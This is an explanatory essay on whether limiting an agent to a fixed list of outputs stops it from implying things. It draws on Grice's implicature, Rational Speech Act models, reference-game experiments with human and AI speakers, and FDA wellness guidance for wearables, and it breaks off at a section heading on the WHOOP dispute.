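# Whether restricting an agent's outputs can stop it communicating by implication

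## How a choice can say more than its words

Many people and machines that deal with the public must choose what they say from a fixed list. For example, a clinic might allow its reception staff to say only "all clear" or "please come in" when they phone patients about test results. A receptionist calls a patient who had a blood test and says "please come in". She hasn't mentioned a disease or the patient's blood, but the patient hangs up believing that the test found something wrong. How listeners draw such conclusions is a topic in pragmatics, the branch of linguistics and philosophy that studies what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words.

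The clinic's two sentences form a *closed set*, a fixed list of outputs or actions from which an agent must choose. The rule behind them is an *output restriction*, which either limits an agent to a closed set or bars it from a class of statements, such as diagnoses. The clinic is the *deployer*, the company or institution that writes the list and puts the agent to use. The patient inferred an *implied claim*, a claim that the affected person takes an output to convey although no words state it, whether or not anyone meant it.

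Deployers like closed sets because they can check the content in advance. A doctor and a lawyer can review two sentences in a minute, and a receptionist limited to those sentences won't tell a patient, out of tiredness or friendliness, that the lump is probably nothing. The same reasoning explains why a watch may suggest seeing a doctor but not name a disease, and why a court clerk may hand over a form but not say which argument would win. But the doctor and the lawyer checked each sentence separately, and the patient drew her conclusion from the receptionist's choice of one over the other.

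### Grice's account

The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gave the account of such conclusions that most later work either builds on or argues with. He started from the observation that conversation is normally a joint effort with some accepted purpose. Participants therefore expect one another to follow what he named the cooperative principle, which is roughly to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at the point it has reached. Under it he placed four groups of maxims:

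- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

These expectations apply to actions as well as speech. A man mending a car who needs four screws expects his helper to hand him four, rather than two or six, and someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed a good book. Grice wanted to treat talking as one kind of rational, purposeful behaviour, so his expectations also apply to agents whose closed set of outputs contains actions, such as sending a form or sounding a tone.

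An *implicature* is what a speaker means by an utterance beyond what its words literally say, and listeners can work it out by asking what would make the utterance a sensible contribution. The best-known example is a reference letter. A tutor writes on behalf of a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy, and the letter reports only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he came to tutorials regularly. Grice explains how the reader gets from this to a damning verdict:

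1. The tutor is not refusing to cooperate, since in that case he need not have written at all.
2. He is not short of information, because the man was his pupil.
3. He knows that the reader wants to hear more than this.
4. So there must be something he wishes to get across but is reluctant to write down, and that makes sense only if he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.

The general form of the argument has one more step. The speaker knows that the hearer can follow the reasoning and does nothing to stop it, so he intends the hearer to reach the conclusion, or is "at least willing to allow" it. The second possibility matters for the clinic because a receptionist who has made two hundred of these calls knows what patients infer from "please come in". She can wish they didn't infer it and still count as willing to allow it.

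The patient reasons in a similar way. The receptionist rang about the test, so her words should be relevant to it. She had a sentence for good news and knew the patient hoped for good news, so she would have used that sentence if it had been true. The inference depends on the *alternatives*, the other outputs the agent could have chosen, because listeners interpret the chosen output by comparing it with them.

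The alternatives also explain why an output restriction sometimes does stop an implicature. Suppose the university allowed its tutors to write only about English and attendance, and the reader of the letter knew this. The third and fourth steps would then fail, since the rule would explain the tutor's silence about philosophy. But if the university also permitted the line "his philosophy is excellent" and the tutor left it out, the reader would again infer that the student is poor at philosophy. A restriction that the listener knows about removes conclusions that depend on the absence of things outside the list, but not those that depend on a contrast within the list, and the clinic's list contains such a contrast.

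It also matters whether the listener knows about the restriction. Grice says that a hearer working out an implicature relies on the fact, or at least the supposition, that both parties share the relevant background and know that they do. A patient who has never heard of the two-sentence rule lacks part of that background. She may wonder why the receptionist would not say what was wrong, and conclude that it must be too serious for the phone. The restriction has then produced an implied claim that would not have arisen in a freer conversation.

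Grice's earlier paper *The Causal Theory of Perception* (1961) contains a version of the letter that bears even more directly on checking content in advance. A tutor at Collections (an Oxford college's end-of-term review of its students) reports only that Jones has beautiful handwriting and writes grammatical English. Grice thought the implication in this example came from the speaker, and from the speaker's saying just that and no more, rather than from the words or the proposition they state. He added that the implication is not *detachable*, meaning that any other way of making the same assertion in the same setting would carry it too. A clinic that softens "please come in" to "the doctor would like a word" therefore still implies the same thing. On this analysis, a reviewer who checks the list for forbidden content is checking only what its items state, which is not the source of the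 implication.

Linguists mostly accept the outline of this theory but dispute the details. In *Conversational Implicature*, a survey of the field, Allott describes two weaknesses that matter here. The maxims can show that a speaker must have meant something more without showing what it was. "Please come in" might point to an abnormal result, a spoiled sample or an unsigned form. When the list of possible explanations is open, the implicature is vague too. Patients often fill it in with whatever they fear most, and it is then hard to say how much of the conclusion came from the speaker.

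The other weakness is that many people who receive outputs from a closed set have little reason to assume the sender is cooperating. In one courtroom exchange that Allott reproduces, counsel asks whether something happened on many occasions and the defendant answers "Not many". Between friends this would imply that it happened on some. Counsel cannot rely on that implication and has to ask. But hostility does not always block implicature. An interrogator who tells a prisoner to enjoy his cigarette because it is the last he will ever have can convey that an execution is near. Allott concludes that listeners need only assume that the speaker is rational and wants to be understood. Someone who distrusts an institution can still assume both things about it.

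### What advice takes for granted

"Please come in" is a request, and requests raise a slightly different issue from reports, because a speaker can perform one act by way of another. In the simplest cases, according to Searle's *Indirect speech acts* (1975), a speaker means exactly and literally what he says. Ruytenbeek's *Indirect Speech Acts* gives the standard sort of example, in which a person in a stuffy room says "Open the window" and thereby directly requests that someone open it. "Can you pass the salad?" has the form of a question about ability, but the speaker uses it to make a request. An act performed by way of another, such as this request or a warning, is called an *indirect speech act*. Most theorists now class these acts as implicatures in which the speaker implies a further act as well as, or instead of, a further proposition.

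Searle's idea of a *preparatory condition* is more useful here. It is something that must be true, or that the speaker must believe, for a speech act to work properly. A course page at Hong Kong Polytechnic University illustrates it with apologies. Under Searle's rules, a speaker who apologises must express regret for something he did and believe that it was bad for the hearer. So a company that says "we are sorry" has taken for granted that something bad happened, even if its lawyers have deleted every sentence that says so. The page also notes that real usage is looser than the rules, since parents apologise for what their children did.

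Advice and warnings also have preparatory conditions. Someone who warns a person of an event thinks that it will happen and will not be in the person's interest, and it must not be clear that the person already knows. Someone who advises an action must have some reason to believe that it will benefit the hearer, and it must not be obvious to both of them that the hearer would do it anyway. An adviser who says "see a doctor" assumes that there is some reason to go and that the hearer was not already going, even though she has not said that the hearer is ill. A rule that forbids diagnoses but permits referrals allows every referral to convey these assumptions.

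"See a doctor" implies less than patients tend to think. It implies that there is some reason to go, but the reason might be that everyone over fifty should have a check-up, which reveals very little about the person on the phone. The implication that there is some reason is hard to take back, though. Adding "though I have no reason to think it would do you any good" withdraws the advice instead of correcting a misunderstanding. The speaker can comfortably correct the hearer's guess about *which* reason it was, for example by adding "it's only for your tetanus jab".

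Some philosophers think advising is close to commanding and that its authority comes from knowledge of what is good for the hearer. Others think it is a form of assertion, in which the adviser makes a claim that bears on the hearer's decision. If the second view is right, a deployer that bans health claims but allows health advice is banning some assertions about health and allowing others.

### Three routes to an implied claim

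So far the patient has been reasoning about what somebody meant, but she doesn't have to. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two easily confused uses of the verb "mean". He called the first natural meaning, as in "those spots mean measles". Nobody meant anything by the spots, and we can't say they meant measles if the man didn't have measles. He called the second non-natural meaning, as in "three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full". Here the conductor meant something, or should have, and the rings still meant that the bus was full even if he was mistaken and there were seats.

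Implicature and codes both fall on the bell's side of this line, because both depend on a speaker's intentions. But they work differently enough to treat separately. Together with the other side of the line, that makes three ways an output can lead someone to an implied claim.

*Convention* is a code fixed in advance. If the clinic's leaflet tells patients that staff will ask them to come in whenever a result is abnormal, then "please come in" works like the three rings, and the patient only has to look up what it means. *Implicature* needs no code. The patient works out what the receptionist must have had in mind, given what else she could have said. *Evidential inference* is a conclusion drawn from the fact that an action occurred, without assuming that anyone meant to convey it. People treat a smoke alarm this way when they reason back from the sound to what tends to set it off. This has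 the same structure as natural meaning in the strict sense, but it is looser because the cause may turn out to be burnt toast rather than a fire.

Two examples from Grice give a good test for telling the last two apart. In one, a man shows Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y being unduly familiar with Mrs. X. In the other, the man draws the same scene and shows Mr. X the drawing. The photograph would make Mr. X suspicious even if he had found it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he took it as an attempt to inform him rather than a doodle. We can therefore test any output by asking whether people would still reach the same conclusion if they believed nobody was trying to tell them anything. In the clinic example, they surely would. Suppose the patient learns that a computer dials the number and plays the recording whenever a value falls outside the normal range. She would be just as worried,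 even though no caller was trying to tell her anything.

Evidence does not become a message just because someone intends it to have an effect. Grice describes a child who feels faint and lets its mother see how pale it is, hoping that she will draw her own conclusions. In his view, the child has openly let her know something but has not told her. He also considers an examiner who fails a candidate. The candidate may feel humiliated, and a vindictive examiner may even want him to feel that way and to recognize that intention, but the failing mark does not thereby *mean* an insult. Candidates can draw painful conclusions from a mark even when the only options are pass and fail.

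One output can communicate by all three routes at once, and one route can turn into another. Grice allowed that what begins as an implicature may become a convention. If a clinic publishes no code but says "please come in" to patients with bad results for ten years, people in the town will come to treat the phrase as a code for bad results. Implicature, the middle route, is the hardest to apply to machines, because it is doubtful whether something without intentions can imply anything. Grice hesitated over traffic lights. He found it odd to say that the Corporation meant by the red light that traffic was to stop, though he thought there was "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions".

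### What a disclaimer can undo

Separating the routes is useful in practice because they respond to different remedies. *Cancellation* means blocking an implicature by saying or showing that it is not meant. Following Grice, Allott distinguishes two forms. A speaker cancels explicitly by adding a clause, as when a woman offered chocolate cake replies that she is on a diet but is going to have some anyway. In contextual cancellation, the setting makes clear that the usual implication does not apply. A man who says that his wife is in the kitchen or the bedroom normally implies that he does not know which. A spokesman who announces that the next conference will be in Geneva or New York perhaps does not imply this, since he may be choosing not to say which.

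Cancellation is possible because the hearer looks for the best explanation of the speaker's words, and a better one can replace the first. Grice noticed a limit to this in 1961, in his example of Jones's handwriting. The tutor may add that he does not mean to imply that Jones is no good at philosophy. The whole remark is then odd but intelligible, and nobody can still say that he implied it. Grice conceded that the tutor's colleagues might still conclude that Jones was no good at philosophy if the tutor had nothing else to say. The disclaimer settles what the tutor meant, but it gives his colleagues no other reason why a philosophy tutor would talk about handwriting.

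For evidential inference, simple arithmetic shows the limit. Suppose the clinic tests 1,000 people and 50 have abnormal results. Staff say "please come in" to those 50, and to 50 others whose samples leaked or whose forms need a signature. A patient's chance of an abnormal result is 5% before the call and 50% after she hears "please come in", because 50 of the 100 people called have one. Now suppose the receptionist adds to every call that a request to come in does not mean anything is wrong. This is true, but because all 100 patients hear it, it doesn't help any of them tell which group they are in, and the chance stays at 50%.

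The clinic can change the number only by changing when it says the words. If it asked all 1,000 patients to come in, each patient's probability would stay at 5% after the call. This is a *uniform policy*, a rule under which the output is the same whatever the agent knows about the person or the facts. If patients know about the policy, that context also cancels the implicature. But 900 people who could have had good news by phone would have to wait for a needless appointment to hear it.

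### The hopeful answer

The clinic example may oversimplify which of these routes an output restriction closes. The simple answer is that it closes the one that matters, because an agent that cannot state a diagnosis cannot give one.

A single choice from a short list conveys little information. If timing is ignored, a choice among *n* outputs conveys at most log₂ *n* bits. With two sentences that is one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question, whereas identifying one disease among a thousand equally likely ones takes about ten. The patient who hears "please come in" therefore cannot work out whether she has anaemia or leukaemia, even by considering what else the receptionist could have said. A receptionist free to talk might have told her, though possibly incorrectly.

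Speakers also answer differently for what they say and what they imply. Allott points out that the woman who refused the cake lied if she was not on a diet, but only misled if she was on one and meant to have cake anyway. An agent that can only say "please come in" cannot falsely tell a patient that she has cancer. At worst it leaves her with a false impression, and she contributed to it by drawing the inference. Courts, regulators and frightened patients may not accept this division of responsibility, and they do not all treat it alike.

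The assumption that the listener starts from a thousand possibilities is weak, because she often starts from fewer. If the patient had only an HIV test, and knows that the clinic calls to say "all clear" when the result is negative, she can be almost certain of her diagnosis from which of two approved sentences the clinic uses. The reviewers who approved those sentences could not have seen this by reading them, because it depends on which test she had.

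## Experiments in which speakers have only a few words

The patient who hears "please come in" is an invented example, as are most of Grice's. Psychologists have since tested the same kind of reasoning on real listeners with *reference games*, in which a speaker tries to make a listener pick one object from a small display, usually by sending a single word from a short list. The experimenter fixes this closed set of words, both players see the same objects, and the speaker can't use tone of voice or add a second sentence. If listeners conclude more than the word literally means, they must be getting it from the speaker's choice of that word over the others, or from what they expected before they heard it.

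### Betting on a word

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) reports the best-known version of this experiment. Frank and Goodman showed each of 745 online participants a display of three objects, which differed in two of three properties (colour, shape and texture). They varied how many objects shared each feature of a target object, which gave seven kinds of display. Each participant answered one question by dividing 100 points among the possible answers, as in a bet.

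Acting as speakers, 206 people saw one object marked and bet on which of two words, such as "blue" or "circle", they would use to pick it out. Another 263, acting as listeners, read that someone had used the word "blue" and bet on which object that person meant. The other 276 also bet on an object, but read that the speaker had used a word they did not know. Frank and Goodman included this last group because some objects attract more attention than others, and they needed to know which object people would expect a speaker to mention before hearing an informative word.

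Their model of the speaker, explained below, predicted the speakers' average bets with a correlation of 0.98. The unknown-word bets hardly correlated with the listeners' bets (0.19), so listeners were not just picking whatever caught their eye. When Frank and Goodman combined the unknown-word bets with the model of the speaker, the correlation with listeners' bets rose to 0.99. This slightly overstates the model's accuracy because some predictions were trivial, since nobody who hears "blue" bets on a green object. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation was still high, at 0.87. These correlations are between averages, so they show that listeners as a group bet as the model predicts, but not how many individual listeners do.

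### The Rational Speech Act model

Researchers now call this family of models *Rational Speech Act* (RSA) models. *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) explains that listeners in these models interpret words by reasoning about how speakers choose them, and speakers choose words by reasoning about how listeners will interpret them. To keep this reasoning from continuing forever, the model starts from an imaginary listener who does not reason about anyone.

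This *literal listener* rules out the objects that the word does not fit and treats the rest as equally likely. If |w| is the number of objects that word w fits, then the probability she gives to object o is:

L₀(o | w) = 1/|w| if w fits o, and 0 otherwise

The *speaker* wants this literal listener to find the right object, and prefers words that make that likely and cost little effort:

S(w | o) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(o | w) − cost(w)])

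The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The number α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best word. She chooses at random when α = 0 and gets closer to always choosing the best word as α grows. Frank and Goodman set α to 1 and assumed that all words take equal effort to say. The speaker then chooses each word that fits the object with a probability proportional to 1/|w|, so a word that fits one object is twice as likely as a word that fits two.

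The *pragmatic listener* then works backwards from the word to the object by Bayes' rule:

L(o | w) ∝ S(w | o) × P(o)

P(o) is the probability the listener assigned to object o before hearing anything. The formulas have no separate terms for Grice's maxims of Quantity and Relation, but a speaker who wants the listener to succeed will follow them anyway, and a listener who assumes this can interpret her words on that basis.

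### Taking a word off the list

Suppose the display holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, all equally likely, and the speaker may say "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". If the listener hears "blue" and takes it literally, the blue square and the blue circle are each 50% likely.

The pragmatic listener works out how often the speaker would say "blue" for each object. For the blue square, the speaker could say "blue" or "square". Each word fits two objects, so she says "blue" half the time. For the blue circle, she could say "blue", which fits two objects, or "circle", which fits only one, so she says "blue" a third of the time. Comparing 1/2 with 1/3 gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. The listener favours the square because the speaker could have said "circle" and didn't.

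If "circle" is taken off the list and the listener knows this, the speaker must always say "blue" for the blue circle. The probability of hearing "blue" is then 1 for the blue circle and 1/2 for the other blue object, so the listener's preference switches to the blue circle.

| Object | Speaker says "blue" (four words) | Listener's probability | Speaker says "blue" ("circle" removed) | Listener's probability |
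|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0.4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer might have removed "circle" from the list so that nobody would be told the object is a circle. But "blue" suggests a circle more strongly on the shorter list than it did before, so listeners can still make that inference.

Not knowing about the restriction lowers the listener's accuracy more than the restriction itself does. If she knows the rule and always guesses the likeliest object, she is right 78% of the time with four words and 72% with three. A listener who thinks "circle" is still available will keep taking "blue" to mean the square, so she never finds the blue circle, and her success rate falls to 56%. The patient who has never heard of the clinic's two-sentence rule is in the same position.

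A shorter list of allowed words can remove the inference entirely. If the speaker may say only "blue" or "green", a listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square and the blue circle a 50% chance each, because the speaker would use the same word for either. But this works because the speaker can no longer tell anyone the shape, even someone who needs to know it, and the listener still learns the colour.

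Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, tested listeners on a game with this kind of gap in the vocabulary. They told participants that speakers had no message for "square" or "blue", and had them play three rounds as the speaker so that they understood what was missing. In the critical rounds, the display might contain a red square and a red triangle, and the message was "red". A speaker who wanted the triangle could have sent "triangle", whereas "red" was the only way to indicate the square. Participants who believed an adult had sent the message gave the square an average of 70.8 points out of 100. A literal reading gives 50, and the model with α = 1 gives 75.

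So people can take a gap in the list into account, but not everyone does. When Mayn and colleagues asked the 40 participants in this group to explain one of their answers, 17 described the reasoning correctly, while 16 said they had guessed between the two red objects. Some participants therefore inferred much more than the approved word's literal meaning and others inferred nothing more, although all had received the same explanation of the rules.

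In all these games the listener gets one message. *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games* (Khani, Goodman and Liang, 2018) describes a game in which pairs of people could exchange several messages of up to two English words each. One player could see a letter on each object and the other could see a digit, and together they had to find the object with, say, the letter B and the digit 2. The software accepted only words in an English dictionary, so players could not get round the limit by running words together. The 168 pairs who finished played 1,680 games and needed about three moves per game, including the final click. A model in which players reasoned about each other's strategy predicted people's moves better than the same model without that reasoning. In one example, a player says "square" and the partner answers "circle". The first player can conclude that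 the square is wrong, since otherwise the partner would have clicked on it. Limiting each message therefore does not limit what a series of messages can convey, partly because players can also draw conclusions from moves their partner could have made but didn't.

### Speakers who do not know

Listeners compare the chosen word with the alternatives because they assume the speaker had a reason for choosing it. Several experiments have weakened that assumption to see whether listeners' inferences change.

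In *Knowledge and Implicature* (2013), Goodman and Stuhlmüller varied how much the speaker knew. In one story, Laura receives three letters of a kind that almost always contains cheques. She says how many she has looked at and that some of the letters have cheques inside. "Some" normally implies "not all", because a speaker who knew that all the letters had cheques would have said so. Fifty participants divided $100 in bets among the possible numbers of letters with cheques. When Laura had looked at all three letters, they bet significantly less on three than on two. This difference disappeared when she had looked at only one or two.

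In RSA's explanation, ignorance restricts what a speaker can say. A speaker who has opened only two of the three letters cannot safely say "all", because the third might be empty, and the model gives an infinite penalty to a word that might be false. A listener who knows that "all" was unavailable to her draws no conclusion from its absence.

A second experiment with another fifty people showed that listeners make fine adjustments for what the speaker knows. If Laura has seen two of the three letters and says that one has a cheque, the unopened letter might bring the total to two but cannot bring it to three. Participants bet less on three than on one, and did not bet significantly more on one than on two. Bergen and Grodner (2012), in *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, found that readers use what they know about the speaker's knowledge immediately,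 as they read a sentence. The speaker's knowledge made no difference when the sentence stated the same meaning literally.

Saying that you don't know something may not reliably stop listeners from drawing an inference. Goodman and Stuhlmüller also asked participants whether Laura knew exactly how many letters had cheques. After she had said that she had looked at only two of the three, participants still bet an average of about $35 out of $100 that she knew. The analysis in which the inference disappears cleanly leaves out participants who doubted her ignorance, though the model still fitted well when Goodman and Stuhlmüller included those answers and allowed for the doubt. Patients will probably have similar doubts about a receptionist who says "I haven't seen your results myself". Even a patient who believes her can reason that somebody saw the results and asked her to ring.

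### Speakers who do not choose carefully

Grodner and Sedivy's *The Effect Of Speaker-Specific Information On Pragmatic Inferences* (2011) varied the speaker's reliability instead. Someone who hears "Pick up the tall cup" usually infers that there is also a short cup, since otherwise "the cup" would have been enough. Eye tracking can detect this inference as it happens. If the display contains a tall cup, a short cup and a tall pitcher, listeners tend to look at the tall cup before the speaker has finished saying "cup".

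Fifteen participants followed recorded instructions from an ordinary speaker, and a short cup in the display helped them in this way. Sixteen others heard a speaker who, according to the experimenters, had an impairment that caused language and social problems. This speaker also called a toothbrush a hairbrush, sent people to locations that did not exist, and added an adjective to 197 of 234 descriptions that would have worked without one. The short cup made no difference to these listeners. They were as quick as the first group to use the literal meaning of "tall", so they were still paying attention, but they no longer treated the adjective as a deliberate choice.

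The groups were small, and one of the main statistical comparisons held across participants but not across objects. Grodner and Sedivy also combined three signs of unreliability, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the speaker's behaviour. In *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability*, Gardner and colleagues (2021) replicated the result and then dropped the description of the speaker. Listeners who heard only the odd instructions also stopped drawing the inference. This suggests that people learn from experience whether a source's choices mean anything. An alert that usually sounds for no reason should likewise lose its implications and most of its usefulness.

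Mayn and colleagues led one group of participants to believe that the messages came from a four-year-old at a local kindergarten. The display, the messages and the gaps in the vocabulary stayed the same. This group gave the red square 57.3 points, compared with 70.8 when the speaker was an adult. In a second experiment, 160 people saw a photograph of a child, and the effect was a little over half as large.

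In the model, the listener thinks there is some probability λ that the speaker always picks the best message, and otherwise assumes that the speaker picks any true message at random. Even if λ is zero, the listener should give the red square a probability of two thirds. A child who picks true messages at random will always say "red" for the square, because no other message fits it, but will say "red" for the triangle only half the time. The participants gave the square less than two thirds, so they discounted the child's message more than they should have even if the child was picking true messages at random.

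A machine's output can carry information even if nothing behind it is trying to inform anyone. Because the list of words is limited, "red" can be evidence for the square, whatever the sender intends. Listeners who think the sender isn't clever enough to imply anything may miss that evidence, but a careful listener can still use it.

Listeners also make allowances for a speaker's limited command of a language. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews a study in which a speaker looks into a refrigerator containing bananas, apples and pears but mentions only the bananas and apples. Participants attributed the omission to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often when the speaker was non-native. An output restriction is also a kind of inability, and people who know about it can make the same allowance.

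### Speakers that people take to be machines

Many of the agents limited to a closed set of outputs are software, so it matters whether people draw these inferences from a machine. Experiments so far have had conflicting results, partly because they gave participants different tasks.

Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, told listeners that an ambiguous message came from either an adult or ChatGPT. Listeners interpreted the same message less pragmatically when they believed ChatGPT had sent it, although they rated its abilities highly. The reason seems to differ from the case of the four-year-old, where people doubted that the child could choose words well. Listeners seem to have thought that ChatGPT could do so, but to have been less sure that it was choosing words for their benefit.

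Pilot experiments by Rick Nouwen point the other way. Nouwen's slides for the talk *Human Agency & Theories of Machine* describe a reference game with pictures of fruit in which the speaker was a bot. Participants could answer that the bot had made an error. In one pilot, 96% of responses fitted pragmatic reasoning, about the same as the 94% in a version with a human speaker. In another, 64% did, and 29% treated the bot as confused. A further pilot varied how much the bot claimed to know. Nouwen classed all the responses as pragmatic when it claimed full knowledge, and 73% when it did not. The slides give no sample sizes, so these numbers suggest only that people *can* reason about a bot in this way. Nouwen's explanation is that people can do so without believing the bot has a mind, by asking what an idealised speaker would have meant by the same word.

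*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) reports the largest test with an AI assistant, using a task much less like a game. In it, 114 people watched 24 changing numbers for four delivery drones and clicked on any that became critical. A spoken assistant helped, but it did not have time to announce everything. For 56 participants, it named each problem in full, in order ("drone 3, battery low"), until its time ran out. For the other 58, it used a model of what the listener already knew from a briefing to leave out what she could work out. Someone who expected trouble with drone 3 might hear only "battery low".

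After these incomplete alerts, participants' first click was correct 92.7% of the time. Someone using only the words would have been right about 29% of the time. By the end of the scene, participants had found a right answer for 95.3% of incomplete alerts and 97.9% of complete ones. Working out the missing part added about 0.6 seconds between the end of the alert and the click, but the incomplete alerts were more than a second shorter, so participants still clicked sooner overall.

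Das and colleagues counted a click as correct if it fell on any critical number that fit the words, and participants could also read the numbers themselves, so 92.7% probably overstates how much they learned from the alert. No group was led to believe that a human was speaking, so the study can't show that people treat an AI like a person. It does show that people will fill in what an AI leaves out when the missing part is useful and they have the background to supply it. Deployers therefore take a risk if they assume that users will interpret a terse automatic message only literally.

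The inferences people draw seem to depend on whether they believe there is a sender, as well as on who the sender is. Porrini, Surian and Pouscoulous (2025), in *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures*, gave 195 people a card game with clues such as "On the winning card, some of the symbols are stars". One card lay face up and showed only stars, and the other was covered. Players who took "some" to mean "not all" had to choose the covered card. About half the participants believed the clues came from another person who knew the answer and wanted to help. They drew the inference more often than the others, who just saw sentences on a screen. Porrini and colleagues also cite earlier work by Dulcinati, in which players inferred more from a virtual partner presented as a teammate than from one presented as an opponent.

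These results suggest that people read somewhat less implicature into messages from a cold, impersonal system than into messages from a friendly one with a name. This should give deployers little reassurance, because believing that the sender is a machine, a child or a stranger only weakens inferences about what somebody *meant*. People can still treat the message as evidence, as the patient can when a computer calls her.

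### From coloured shapes to test results

Participants in these games had little to lose, since they were playing for a small payment and the worst outcome was picking the wrong shape. Fear might make people search harder for a hidden meaning, or it might make them settle on the worst one without much reasoning. We cannot tell which from these experiments, nor can we use an effect size in points out of 100 to predict how many patients will panic.

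The worked example also differs from real diagnosis in its prior probabilities. It made all three objects equally likely, whereas serious diagnoses are usually rare. Suppose that, between the two blue objects, the circle is the target only one time in twenty. With the full list of words, a listener who hears "blue" should give the circle a probability of about 3%. Removing "circle" from the list nearly triples this to about 10%, but the other blue object remains far more likely. A patient who reasons as the model predicts would likewise allow for a disease's rarity, but one who has spent the night reading about the disease may start from a much higher prior, and the same output will then leave her nearly certain she has it.

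The games also give everyone the same list of alternatives. Outside the laboratory, listeners have to think of their own, though the question before an output can suggest them. Ginige Batlle and Rohde, in *Expectations in implicatures*, gave 35 people short dialogues and found that they drew more inferences when the preceding question had suggested a relevant alternative. In one dialogue, a question about a house is answered with "It's small", and people were readier to take this as conveying "tiny" or "not tiny" depending on what the question had led them to expect.

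If someone has just asked whether a house is tiny, the answer "small" suggests that it isn't. It suggests this less often if the question was only whether the speaker had been there. Similarly, a patient who asks "Was it normal?" and hears "please come in" may infer that it wasn't, because her question supplied "normal" as an alternative answer. The clinic's reviewers had no control over what she asked.

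Relevance theory, which Unger and Buschmeier (2025) turn into a probabilistic model in *Conversational Implicatures*, offers a rival account of how people interpret utterances. Listeners try interpretations in the order in which these come to mind and stop at the first that makes the utterance worth their attention, so they do not need to compare it with a list of other utterances. For a patient waiting for a cancer test, that interpretation is probably cancer. If this account is more accurate, editing the list will change her conclusion less than RSA predicts, because she wasn't thinking much about the list.

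The direction of the effects carries over to other settings better than the exact probabilities, which are specific to the games. Listeners consider what else a speaker could have said, adjust when they know that an option was missing, and infer less when they have another explanation for the choice.

### What people infer from the list itself

So far, listeners have taken the list as given and drawn conclusions from the item the speaker chose. People can also reason about the choices of whoever wrote the list.

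Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, studied implication without words. Sixty people who knew which key opened which door designed simple rooms on a screen by placing identical-looking keys on trays. Fifty others saw the rooms and judged what each key opened. In one room, a key lay on a tray halfway between two doors, so distance gave no clue. People still favoured the second door, because a helpful designer would have put a key to the first door on a tray nearer to it.

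A model of designers who anticipated users' reasoning matched the real placements far better than a model of designers who only saved users some walking (correlations of 0.95 and 0.32). The evidence about users is weaker, because their judgements correlated almost as well with a model based on distance alone (0.91) as with a model of users who reasoned about the designer (0.95). Ying and colleagues also told users that a person had designed the room to help them, which a customer looking at a company's menu may not believe.

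The same reasoning applies to defaults, which can affect decisions with real stakes. A *default* is the option that applies to people who do nothing, such as being an organ donor unless they opt out. In four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, reported in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) found that policymakers' attitudes show in the defaults they choose, and that people take the default to be the recommended course of action. A form that offers both options and contains no advice can still imply a recommendation, because someone had to decide what would happen to people who picked neither.

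McKenzie and colleagues say this is only part of why people stay with defaults, since changing one also takes effort. It is still a problem for a deployer who assumes that a list is neutral because each item on it is. People who know that a law or a coin toss set the default have another explanation for it and should infer less of a recommendation, much as Laura's listeners inferred less once they believed she hadn't opened all the letters.

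The same goes for adding an item. Suppose the clinic gives its receptionists a third sentence, "please come in and bring someone with you", to be kind to patients who are about to get very bad news. Patients who know the list can now relax a little if they hear only "please come in", while those who hear the new sentence have in effect been told by phone that the news is very bad.

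## Health wearables that may suggest a doctor but not name a disease

In the United States, companies that make *wearables*, such as watches, rings and wristbands that track the body, follow a rule much like the clinic's. They may tell a user that a doctor's opinion could help, but not what might be wrong, unless they first take the product through review as a medical device.

The rule comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Since 2016 a law called the 21st Century Cures Act has exempted software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease. In FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document of 6 January, the agency explains how it applies the exemption and adds that it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products at all. A wellness product may notify its user that "evaluation by a healthcare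 professional may be helpful" when a reading falls outside the range appropriate for wellness use. The notification must meet four conditions:

- It does not name a specific disease or medical condition.
- It does not characterise the reading as "abnormal, pathological, or diagnostic".
- It contains no clinical thresholds, diagnoses or treatment recommendations.
- It does not amount to ongoing alerts or monitoring for managing a disease.

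The guidance isn't binding, even on the FDA, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because the agency doesn't plan to act against those that do. The law firm Cooley notes in *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* that the 2019 edition did not mention notifications. Meanwhile, the FDA had treated alerts as evidence that a product was diagnostic, as in its 2021 warning letter to the baby-monitor company Owlet. Companies that sent such notifications before 2026 therefore risked FDA action.

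The FDA pays attention to implication mainly in advertising. In one of its examples, a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure counts as a wellness product if the company has validated the blood pressure values, but not if its claims "implied the product's use in a medical or clinical context". The guidance has no matching test for what a notification implies, and its conditions for notifications mostly concern what the words state.

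A company may advertise that its product "may help living well with" a chronic disease such as type 2 diabetes, but the FDA disqualifies products that refer to specific diseases in their labels or on their screens. Cooley could not see how such a product would send notifications without mentioning the disease. If the company leaves the name out, someone who bought the app to help her live with diabetes will still assume that any suggestion to see a doctor is about her diabetes.

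### The WHOOP dispute

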